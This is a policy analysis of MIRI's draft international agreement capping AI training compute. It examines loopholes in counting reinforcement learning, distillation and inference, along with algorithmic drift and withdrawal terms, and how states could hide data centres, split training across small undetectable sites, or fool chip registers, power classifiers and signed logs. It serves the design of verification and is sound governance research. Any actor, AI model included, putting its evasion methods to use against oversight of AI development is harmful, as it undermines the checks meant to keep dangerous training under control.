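The text applies the 10^23 limit to any run after a model's main training, but according to the commentary, the limit is meant for models that existed before the agreement. A government could cite the commentary to claim the higher limit of 10^24 for reinforcement learning on its new models. Under the Vienna rules, the ordinary meaning of the text should prevail, since the commentary would be at most supplementary evidence. Negotiators could avoid the dispute by deleting one of the two conflicting statements.

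A larger gap concerns reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training then adjusts it to make the successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, the same process a finished model uses to answer a user. On a narrow reading, only the adjustment "optimises" anything, so only the compute used for the adjustment counts towards the cap.

The choice can greatly change the total. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token (a word or part of one) and about six to learn from it. If a developer keeps one attempt in ten, each token in the training set takes about 20 operations per parameter to produce and 6 to learn from, so the narrow reading leaves out about 77 per cent of the computation. The definition lists reinforcement learning as a process, which supports counting everything. That argument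 is weaker if one data centre produces the attempts in March and another trains on the stored results in June, because the attempts then look like ordinary data.

A developer can go further with distillation, in which a large model answers millions of questions and a smaller one is trained to imitate the answers. Under the draft, only training the smaller model clearly counts towards the cap. The dozens of models that passed 10^24 before the agreement could all serve as teachers, and anyone can already download many of them. The draft addresses distillation mainly through its approved list of techniques, from which the technical body could omit it, and through the inspectors' right to see the training data, but neither applies to runs below 10^22.

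Adding the teacher's computation to the student's total would close the gap, but text written by AI is now all over the internet. A university that trained a small model on ordinary web pages might therefore have to count the computation of every large model whose output it had collected. A workable rule would probably count a teacher's computation only when the developer had deliberately used the teacher to produce training data.

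### Computation spent on answers

The draft doesn't count the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. Its definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes those that don't change a model's parameters, and it lists prompting among the exclusions. A state can therefore train a model up to the cap and then run it a thousand times longer on each problem without having to reinterpret the definition.

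This is the fourth route in *Beyond Training*, which also found that no existing threshold, including the EU's, covers inference. The paper suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons for longer. If so, a model trained at the draft's cap could match one trained with a hundred times as much compute.

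A state that made up for less training with more inference would need the extra computation every time it used the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using ten to a hundred times more computation in training reduces the computation needed for inference roughly tenfold. If the same rate holds in reverse, a developer that trained with a hundredth of the computation would need 10 to 100 times more for each answer. That increase would ruin a chatbot business, but it would matter much less to an intelligence agency with a few hundred important problems.

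Scher and colleagues accept the omission because they want people to keep using existing AI, and because monitoring what people ask a model to do is much more intrusive than monitoring whether someone is training one. They judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, but a government negotiating now would have to make that judgement again. They also want to restrict research into better inference methods, but they say so in the commentary, not in the article. The article's example refers to methods for *training* general-purpose systems, so a laboratory could claim that the article doesn't cover its work on longer reasoning.

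Barnett, who also worked on the draft, points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. But a cap on training gives inspectors no reason to object to a data centre full of chips running inference, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge. For example, a system that updates its own parameters while it works would be doing both at once.

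### Military programmes

The draft contains no military exemption. Each party promises not to exceed the limits itself and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction do so, which covers a defence ministry.

A ministry could more easily exploit the provisions for specialised AI. The technical body may authorise larger training runs for self-driving cars, medicine and other activities that its director-general considers safe, and the agreement's article on research leaves "application-specific" work unrestricted. A general could call a model a logistics application even if it read intercepted messages and wrote software as well as planning supply routes. The technical body could refuse to authorise a larger run for such a model, but it might not hear about research that the government had classified as unrestricted.

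The draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, with more reliance on automated measurements, but it sets no test for which facilities count as sensitive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces may not want any monitoring of their data centres. Barnett lists the same reluctance among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI at all.

A party that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. While the council consists of the United States and China, each can veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this provision, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. That rule is probably the most important one for negotiators to copy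 from the convention.

### How a fixed cap weakens

Apart from these disputes, a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP will allow increasingly capable models if developers keep finding better network designs, training methods and data, because they will need less computation for the same result. This can happen even if every party complies and the text of the limit stays the same.

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that needs *C* today will need *C*/*g*^*t* in *t* years. Choosing *g* is difficult. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects several estimates. One, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the computation needed halves every 8.4 months. Another, based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, is an improvement of 3.22 times a year after adjusting for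 better hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year, and Barnett gives three to 60.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | FLOP needed after two years for what takes 10^24 today |
|---|---|---|
| 231 language models | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | 1.4 × 10^23 (2.5 × 10^22 to 3.1 × 10^23) |
| Price of running open models | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) | 9.6 × 10^22 (2.2 × 10^22 to 4.2 × 10^23) |
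| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 2.8 × 10^22 to 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Barnett | 3× to 60× | 2.8 × 10^20 to 1.1 × 10^23 |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent intervals in the first row and 90 per cent in the second. The rows are less independent than they look, since the safety report also relies on a 2024 study, probably the one behind the first row. The second row measures the cost of running models, so it may not apply to training.

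On the two central estimates, a developer could after two years stay under the cap and train a model that would have taken seven to ten times as much computation at the start. DeepSeek-V3 was over the limit when it came out in December 2024. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 in December 2026 with about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the cap. At the same rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would drop below the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. At a factor of 60 each year, this would take about 13 months.

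Part of the spread comes from real unevenness in the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models tested on different benchmarks onto one scale and looks for later models that match earlier ones with less computation. It also measures how much capability rises each year for a fixed amount of computation. Those estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units, with a median of about 0.4.

Algorithmic progress also depends on scale. One published estimate puts the efficiency gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the same innovations may yield only about a 20-fold gain in very small models. A low cap might therefore weaken more slowly than a high one, although 10^24 is far above the scale of those small experiments. The same paper attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of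 computation) to replacing an older type of network with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Because such progress comes in jumps, an annual average does little to predict when a cap will next weaken sharply.

Scher and colleagues restrict research because they expect that, if efficiency kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. They are unsure whether governments could monitor all of those computers, and think it would be wrong to do so. The research restriction is the vaguest part of the draft. It covers methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. A laboratory can plausibly say that a 30 per cent cut in computation isn't dramatic, but after four such cuts it would need less than a quarter of the original amount. The technical body may clarify the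 boundary, but either member of the council may veto the clarification.

### Lowering the cap

The most direct remedy for drift is to change a threshold. The technical body's director-general could lower one immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. By comparison, the American government took 17 months to restrict the H20 chip.

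After 30 days, either government can undo the director-general's order and restore the old threshold by withholding its consent. The draft doesn't settle whether the director-general may then issue the same order again, or whether a member could veto it sooner. A government that benefits from the growing room under the cap has no need to reinterpret the agreement, because it can comply with the text and vote against the new threshold.

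Negotiators could reverse this default by having the cap fall automatically, say by half each year, unless both governments agree to keep it. If efficiency tripled each year, the cap would then permit 2.25 times as much effective compute after two years as it did at the start, compared with nine times under a fixed cap. But if the research restrictions worked, the falling cap would needlessly restrict harmless projects, and either government could refuse to relax it.

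Lowering the thresholds can offset improvement for only a few years, after which the agreement would have to rely on its research restrictions. To offset two years of threefold annual improvement, the parties would have to lower the training ban to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and shrink the largest unregistered cluster from 16 H100s to fewer than two. After four years, the cluster limit would be a fifth of one H100. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so some desktop computers would have to be registered.

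The draft lets the technical body test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise the thresholds. These tests would detect capability gains from better training, and possibly from better inference if the testers gave the models plenty of time. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Testing therefore can't prevent the creation of a model that fails, and Barnett argues that its owner may be unable to prove to other states that every copy has been deleted.

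### The presumption about aims and the danger of overreach

States have often evaded limits by lying about their purpose, as the Soviet Union did when it called its Siberian radar a space-tracking station. The draft tries to prevent this by stating that unauthorised AI development that violates the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A government that exceeds the cap therefore cannot defend itself by saying that it only wanted a better translation system. The same clause appears in the treaty text from which the draft developed, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

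However, the presumption does little against scope-stretching, because it applies only to development that violates the limits. A government that counts its hundred runs separately, or leaves out the computation used to generate answers, denies violating them. If its reading stands, the presumption about its aims doesn't apply.

The draft's general ban does not fill the gap, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban covers chemicals missing from its lists. The draft's first article prohibits developing superintelligence "by any means", but the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Any government can deny that its system meets that definition, and no one could safely test whether it does. The article also forbids activities that materially advance towards superintelligence "as described in this Agreement", but a lawyer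 would read that phrase as referring back to the numerical limits.

A more useful rule would treat all training that contributes to one model as a single run, and all data generated for that model as part of the run, unless the developer proves otherwise. It is fair to put the burden of proof on the developer, who has the records.

The presumption could go too far against a state that does violate the limits, because the accused has no stated right to rebut it. A company that miscounted and used 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would be treated like one that set out to build the forbidden system. The draft authorises "protective actions" against such development, from sanctions to cyber operations and military strikes. These must be necessary and proportionate, with force as a last resort, and the Executive Council reviews each one. But a government looking for a pretext could still stretch this provision,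 and because the council acts by consensus, China or the United States could block a finding against its own strike.

When a definition covers systems that nobody intends to restrict, each government has to decide for itself what to overlook, and it gets used to making exceptions. The draft defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. Scher and colleagues admit that this may be too broad and should leave out obviously safe things like spellcheckers. They wrote it broadly because a definition limited to machine learning would encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI. Canfil describes the same advantage of general wording. An explicit list of exempt systems would be safer than leaving each government to make its own exceptions.

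### Leaving instead of reinterpreting

A party may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. As in many arms-control treaties, the party makes that decision itself. The draft differs from those treaties in what it requires before the state leaves. The state must send all its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. It remains exposed to protective actions after it withdraws.

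These terms exist because the cap could otherwise end overnight. A data centre with 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would perform 10^24 FLOP in the first seven hours after the agreement stopped applying to it, and 10^26 in a month. Notice alone gives the other parties time to prepare but does not slow the departing state.

The terms also make a country with a large AI industry very unlikely to withdraw lawfully. George W. Bush could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice and lose nothing he wanted to keep, so he had no use for Sofaer's argument. Under this draft, a president in his position would have to give up the country's data centres to withdraw, and a creative reading of "training run" would look more attractive. The president could also refuse to hand over the data centres. That would be an open breach, and the other parties would then have to decide whether to take the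 protective actions they had written into the agreement.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, prefers an easier exit. He argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, especially when their assessment of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. He recommends four months' notice, which is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a large data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up, he wants members to be able to respond before it finishes building. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. About 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study he cites have notice periods of four months or less.

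A withdrawal clause does not prevent disputes about withdrawal. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Leaving the clause out would be worse, because states would then have more room for the one-sided legal arguments that the clause is supposed to make unnecessary. Under the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty without a withdrawal clause can usually leave only if all parties consent, if the parties intended to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state could also claim a fundamental change of circumstances, which Finke thinks might apply if an outsider came close to overtaking the members.

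Finke also recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume, followed by a gradual rise in the cap. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies conditions under which the whole agreement ends because it has achieved its purpose. The draft has no fixed term and provides for a review every three years. Over three years, threefold annual progress would weaken an unadjusted cap by a factor of 27. A government that expects the limit to rise once known conditions are met has less reason to stretch it in the meantime, although Finke warns that companies would work hard to meet those conditions on paper.

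## Undeclared and divided training runs: what they cost and what gives them away

A government that has no defensible way to reinterpret a compute cap can still exceed it in secret. It can build an undeclared data centre, or divide one training run among many sites that are each too small to require registration.

The second method is a concealed violation of MIRI's draft agreement, although it resembles designing around the limit because each site is legal on its own. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together". MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that this clause is hard to enforce. If inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was connected to any other.

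### Finding a large data centre

Satellites can identify large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* says this is reliable for facilities above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. Such a facility can fit into 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large chiller plants. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside a small building is a good reason to look more closely. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

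The 10-megawatt figure comes from one automated classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the figure only applies to buildings that nobody is trying to hide, and *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out a concealed site with as many as 100,000 H100s, though hiding one would be difficult. Even a site just under 10 megawatts could run 8,000 H100s, which at 40 per cent utilisation perform 10^26 operations in a year, a hundred times the draft's cap.

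Infrared sensors can detect a data centre's heat, which Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider hard to mask, but most factories that use as much electricity give off similar amounts of heat. Electricity records are more specific, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines have the same flat pattern, and the United States alone has 137 known mining sites, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Investigators would also have to obtain the records, and a government hiding a data centre is unlikely to let its utilities hand them over.

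Building a data centre can leave evidence that doesn't depend on detecting its heat or power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends checking the records of companies that supply data centre components, along with news reports and social media posts about building work. Ordinary data centres use the same components, so this evidence is most useful for choosing which sites to inspect.

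*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a data centre on the seabed could support a training run on 100,000 H100s. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be a severe problem. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s. Technicians fix many common faults by hand. In Microsoft's underwater trial off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, servers failed at an eighth of the usual rate, but nobody could repair one until the whole capsule came up.

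An underwater site would be easiest to spot during installation. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables, and commercial ships carry transponders that outsiders can track. But offshore wind farms need similar cables, and a Chinese company already runs commercial underwater data centres off Hainan, so a cable ship near the coast would be weak evidence by itself. Once the site was running, its heat would probably be undetectable except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might pick up its noise, but analysts would struggle to attribute it. Teague and colleagues think a state would more likely build underground or disguise a data centre as a factory.

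### Dividing a run among small sites

Developers usually train a large model in one place because the chips constantly exchange results. A family of methods called DiLoCo, first published in 2023, greatly reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a number of steps, then sends out only the overall change to its copy, compressed. The sites average these changes, update their copies and start again. An ordinary internet connection can carry this much data.

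*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a purpose-built simulator to estimate how far a well-funded developer could take distributed training. The study assumes at most 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed per site, as in MIRI's draft, and connections between sites of 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than those inside a data centre. It also assumes that the authorities are actively searching, with satellites, power and water records, internet monitoring and inspections. The goal was a model similar to Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

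Rahman gives the developer about two years. Normally that would be too long, because a rival could start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. The longest sensible run lasts about

> *T* = 1 / (*g*_H + *g*_S + *g*_I) years,

where the three terms are the continuous annual growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At current rates *T* is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes much slower growth under the draft agreement, which gives 740 days. An agreement that slows AI progress therefore makes slow cheating more worthwhile, although a longer run also gives the authorities more time to find it.

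The simulator multiplies the distributed run's total computation by an efficiency factor, η, to calculate how much computation in a single cluster would achieve the same training. Efficiency falls because copies of the model diverge between exchanges and because compressing the updates makes them less accurate. In most of the simulated networks, the biggest loss comes from averaging many copies that have learned from different data. The simulator then applies a separate penalty because small sites lack the memory for large models, so the developer has to train a smaller model on more data than is ideal for its size.

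The table gives the cheapest network that the simulator found for each target.

| Training target (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Efficiency (η) | FLOP needed for equal quality in one well-planned run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (MIRI's cap) | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3.3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | $6.3 million | 60% | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
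| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 15% | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 (California's SB 53 threshold) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Efficiency is higher in the last row, where the simulator instead had each pair of sites share one copy of the model. The costs exclude electricity, staff and secrecy. Rahman writes that shortening the runs to six months would not change the overall finding, but the cheapest networks only just reach their targets in two years, so they would need roughly four times as many chips.

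The last column of the table does not support Rahman's conclusion that divided training could produce models as capable as current leading ones. For $3.8 billion, the developer would get a model that a single data centre could match with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about the amount estimated for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Rahman points out that the penalty for small models is too harsh in moderate cases, since developers often choose a smaller model because it is cheaper to run. But this is not a moderate case, because the network's ratio of data to model size is 51 times the ideal.

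### Simulated and real results

All the figures in the table come from simulation. The largest published run of this type produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it over the internet with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's cap. According to Rahman, the chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, and the model matched the quality of Meta's Llama-2-70B. The developers compressed the updates 146-fold with almost no loss, compared with the 16-fold compression originally assumed in the simulator.

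That result suggests that the simulator's estimates are, if anything, conservative for models of this size. They are less reliable for large networks of sites. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. The first two rows of the table are fairly well supported because they involve only two and seven sites, but the last two are much more speculative. The real runs were public, so they are no evidence that a secret one would stay hidden.

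Splitting a run among 20 large data centres might cost 30 per cent more than using one, according to an earlier rough estimate. In Rahman's simulator, splitting a 10^25 run roughly triples its cost, but the simulator assumes tiny sites and slow connections. With connections of one gigabit per second, the hardware for that run would cost $13 million instead of $31 million. Large data centres can have much faster links and have enough memory for large models, so the 30 per cent figure is plausible for them. However, they are also much easier to find than tiny sites. One study that Rahman builds on described 23 data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, that would draw more than 400 megawatts each on average.

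Rahman's work led MIRI to change its draft in April 2026. The original definition of a cluster counted only computing speed, so a site could hold 50 older chips with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. MIRI's new memory limit prevents this. MIRI announced that the limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model. In a paper, Rahman estimates that the cost of a 10^25 run would rise by about 50 per cent and that the developer would need about five times as many sites.

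The change does not affect the first row of the table. Sixteen H100s have exactly the permitted amount of memory, so two unregistered sites could still exceed MIRI's own cap within two years.

### What gives a divided run away

A site with 16 H100s would draw roughly 16 to 24 kilowatts, about as much as two or three electric cars charging at home. Investigators could not use satellites or electricity records to distinguish it from a small business, so they would have to rely on internet traffic, purchases and people.

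Internet traffic is the least promising of these. MIRI's draft treats chips as networked if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Rahman's simulated sites need under 40 megabits per second, over 600 times less. Since most traffic is encrypted, investigators could see how much data a site sent and where it went, but not what it contained. An office backing up its files or a household streaming video could look much the same. Slowing everyone's internet would work better, because at 10 megabits per second the simulated cost of a 10^25 run rises to $2.8 billion. Rahman rejects this as politically unacceptable.

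A large network is easier to detect from its purchases. Customs officers can look for imports of AI chips that exceed what a region's declared data centres need, and banks can report unusual payments. A private company would struggle to hide billions of dollars in spending. But a $1.6 million order looks like one from a university or a start-up, and a state can route money through agencies whose budgets are already secret.

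Informants can reveal what a site is for, which the other evidence rarely shows. Every extra site needs people to install and repair its equipment, so dividing a run creates more potential informants. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and three people shared $83 million in a case against Merrill Lynch. The Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Some reports will be wrong, because a technician may mistake an ordinary confidential project for a secret training run, or invent one for the reward.

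MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and so could never keep all its technicians quiet. Rahman estimates fewer than 5,000 sites for a training run of 10^26 FLOP and two for a run of 10^24. A few trusted people could run two sites. Rahman also expects informant programmes to work well against companies but poorly against states, because a foreign government can do little for an informant inside a state project.

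Records found at one site might lead inspectors to others. But training runs that use newer methods can continue after losing some sites, so Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation. The study cites the New START inspections as a precedent, but those took place at declared bases, and the difficulty here is finding the sites.

### If 1 per cent of the world's chips were missing

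Small sites are hard to find, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips more than buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and a chip remains the same object wherever its owner installs it. How well this works depends on how many chips a chip register misses.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Suppose a register misses 1 per cent of the 20 million, or 200,000. MIRI's draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, the missing chips would together perform

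> 200,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

and would reach 10^24 FLOP in 12,600 seconds, or three and a half hours. They would reach 10^26 in about 15 days.

The world's stock has grown since then. The New York Times, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026), reported in July that the stock was expected to double roughly every nine months. At that pace the total would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, and 1 per cent of it could perform 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half.

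Pooling the missing chips would be the hard part. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts, so 200,000 would need at least 130 megawatts. Satellites would have a good chance of finding that much hardware in one place. Splitting the chips into groups of 16 would require 12,500 sites, far more than Rahman simulated. The chips would probably also belong to many owners in many countries. A more realistic case might be a run using 1 per cent of the 1.12 million H100-equivalents that Epoch attributes to China. It would take about two and a half days to reach 10^24 FLOP and nearly nine months to reach 10^26.

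A chip register would have to be nearly complete to rule out secret training runs. Eighty H100s can perform 10^24 operations in a year, so to rule out a run of that size, the register would have to miss fewer than 80 chips in 20 million, which no government could promise. To rule out a run of 10^26 operations in a year, it could miss about 8,000 chips, or 0.04 per cent, which is still a very strict limit.

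The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less worried about the gap. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project with the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This may be right, since MIRI's cap is far below what leading developers now use, and a state that slightly exceeds it gains little. But the timeline depends on how quickly a small project can improve its methods, which is hard to predict so far ahead.

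### Chips made before an agreement

New chips are easier to register than existing ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies' factories could record each new chip and track it to a declared data centre.

For older chips, the register would have to start from sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. The total is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers most sales from revenue, prices and press reports, and the true figure for a given chip could easily be a third lower or 50 per cent higher. Inspectors therefore could not tell whether 1 per cent of chips were missing by subtracting the registered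 chips from Epoch's total.

Manufacturers' own records would be much better. nacicankaya's blog post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* argues that TSMC already holds the unique identifier of every AI chip it has made. The post urges TSMC to publish a cryptographic commitment to this list, which would expose any later changes without revealing the contents. Inspectors could then check any chip they found against the list, but they still wouldn't know where to find the rest.

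Future chips could report their locations by answering signals from servers at known sites, with the delay showing roughly how far away each chip is. Most existing chips lack the security features this requires. Owners could also hide working chips from a register by reporting them as broken or scrapped, so the register would need evidence that those chips no longer work.

The longer governments wait to count existing AI chips, the harder the count will be. If the stock doubles every nine months, a one-year delay will leave them with two and a half times as many chips to trace. Once they start tracking production, these older chips will become a smaller share of the total, but better training methods will let developers do more with any that are missing.

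MIRI's draft would be easier to enforce if it required owners to register every AI chip, including those in groups of 16 or fewer. Inspectors could then establish a violation by finding an unregistered chip, without having to prove that it was part of a larger network. The paperwork would cost little compared with the chips. Owners who bought smuggled chips would have another reason not to register them. Governments could give these owners a few months to register without punishment, which would make it easier to tell old export offences from new secret training.

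## Monitoring declared data centres: what it proves and what it reveals

Inspectors with a complete chip register would know where the hardware is but not what it computes. Suppose a party to MIRI's draft agreement has declared a data centre with 10,000 H100s. At the end of November, it reports that it used the chips that month to answer users' questions and fine-tune existing models within the limits, and that it trained nothing above 10^24 FLOP. The other parties want to know whether the report is true.

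Scher and Thiergart describe a way to test such a report, which they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the month's chip-hours to rule one out. This is harder over longer periods. Over a year, the same run would take only 0.8 per cent of the chip-hours, and a cheating operator could spread it evenly across the months.

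Inspectors would need several kinds of evidence to get that close. The readiness column below mostly follows the April 2026 ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Check | What it can establish | Weakest assumption | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, seals and cameras | The declared chips are in the building and stay there | Nobody adds unregistered chips or alters registered ones between visits | Usable now, if the host admits inspectors |
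| Power and network measurements | Roughly how hard the chips worked and whether they could have trained together | The operator is not disguising its work | Usable now with cooperative operators |
| Signed logs | The operator has not changed its records since making them | The records were true and complete in the first place | Mature mathematics, but recording hardware needs development |
| Partial re-computation | The recorded work produces the recorded results | Both sides trust the computer that repeats the work | Needs research |
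| Security features in chips | Which code a chip ran or how many operations it performed | The chip's owner cannot defeat them | Commercial versions on sale, treaty-grade versions years away |
| Inspectors and interviews | Whether staff accounts fit the records | Staff know the truth and dare to tell it | Usable now |

### Chips, power and cables

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. They would compare the chips with the register, seal the racks and install cameras, mainly to make sure no chip leaves. From the count, they would calculate the 7.2 million chip-hours that the operator must explain. However, visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

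Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives an estimate of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers to check the reports. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Data centres already measure their power use, and researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from power, network traffic and chip activity. The software identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But a classifier that mislabelled 5 per cent of November's chip-hours would get 360,000 wrong, half of what a banned run needs, even if nobody tried to fool it. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their work, according to *Hardware-Level Governance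 of AI Compute*. Scher and Thiergart expect classification from power readings alone to be difficult against a state, though temporary access to the operator's code would help because inspectors could see what known workloads look like.

They think restricting the cables is more promising. Inspectors could divide the data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer questions efficiently, because text takes up little space, but they could not exchange the much larger updates that training across groups normally requires. This would need only small changes to existing equipment and no access to code.

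The bandwidth limit would have to be very tight, because the small sites in Rahman's simulation of distributed training needed less than 40 megabits per second each. A group of 128 H100s could also train a model on its own, reaching 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months at 40 per cent utilisation, so inspectors would need to interrupt or check each group more often than that. The limit also would not stop a group from generating millions of answers for another cluster to train on later.

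### Signed logs and repeated work

The operator could use cryptographic commitments, like the one proposed for TSMC's list of chips, to make its records hard to alter without detection. A commitment is a short string computed from a file. If the operator later produces the file, anyone can check that it matches the string. An operator that commits to its code, data and saved copies of its models throughout November therefore cannot rewrite them in December without detection. It can still commit to a false record, so inspectors also need to test whether the records are true.

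Training is fairly easy to test because each saved copy of a model follows from the previous one, the code and the data. Inspectors can pick a stretch of the log, start from the saved copy, repeat the work and compare the results. They do not have to repeat much. Divide November's log into 72,000 blocks of 100 chip-hours. A party that disguised a run of 10^24 FLOP as permitted work would have had to falsify about 7,000 blocks, or 9.7 per cent. If inspectors repeat 30 blocks at random, their chance of picking at least one false block is

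> 1 − (1 − 0.097)^30 ≈ 95 per cent.

A hundred chips could do this in 30 hours. Inspectors would need about 370 blocks to reach the same confidence for a year-long log.

This calculation assumes that repeating a false block always exposes it. But two honest runs of the same training step can differ slightly, because parallel chips may add numbers in a different order. Inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, and a careful cheat might exploit that tolerance. Re-computation also tests only the work the operator recorded, so inspectors still need the chip count and an estimate of how fast the chips can run.

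Deciding where to repeat the work is harder. The operator will not send its code and models to a rival's computers, and the rival will not trust results from the operator's computers. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from July 2025, proposes a neutral data centre that both sides build, maintain and guard. The operator would send in encrypted data, the inspectors would run their tests on it, and only the results would come out. Scher and Thiergart also want such a facility but call it "a tall order".

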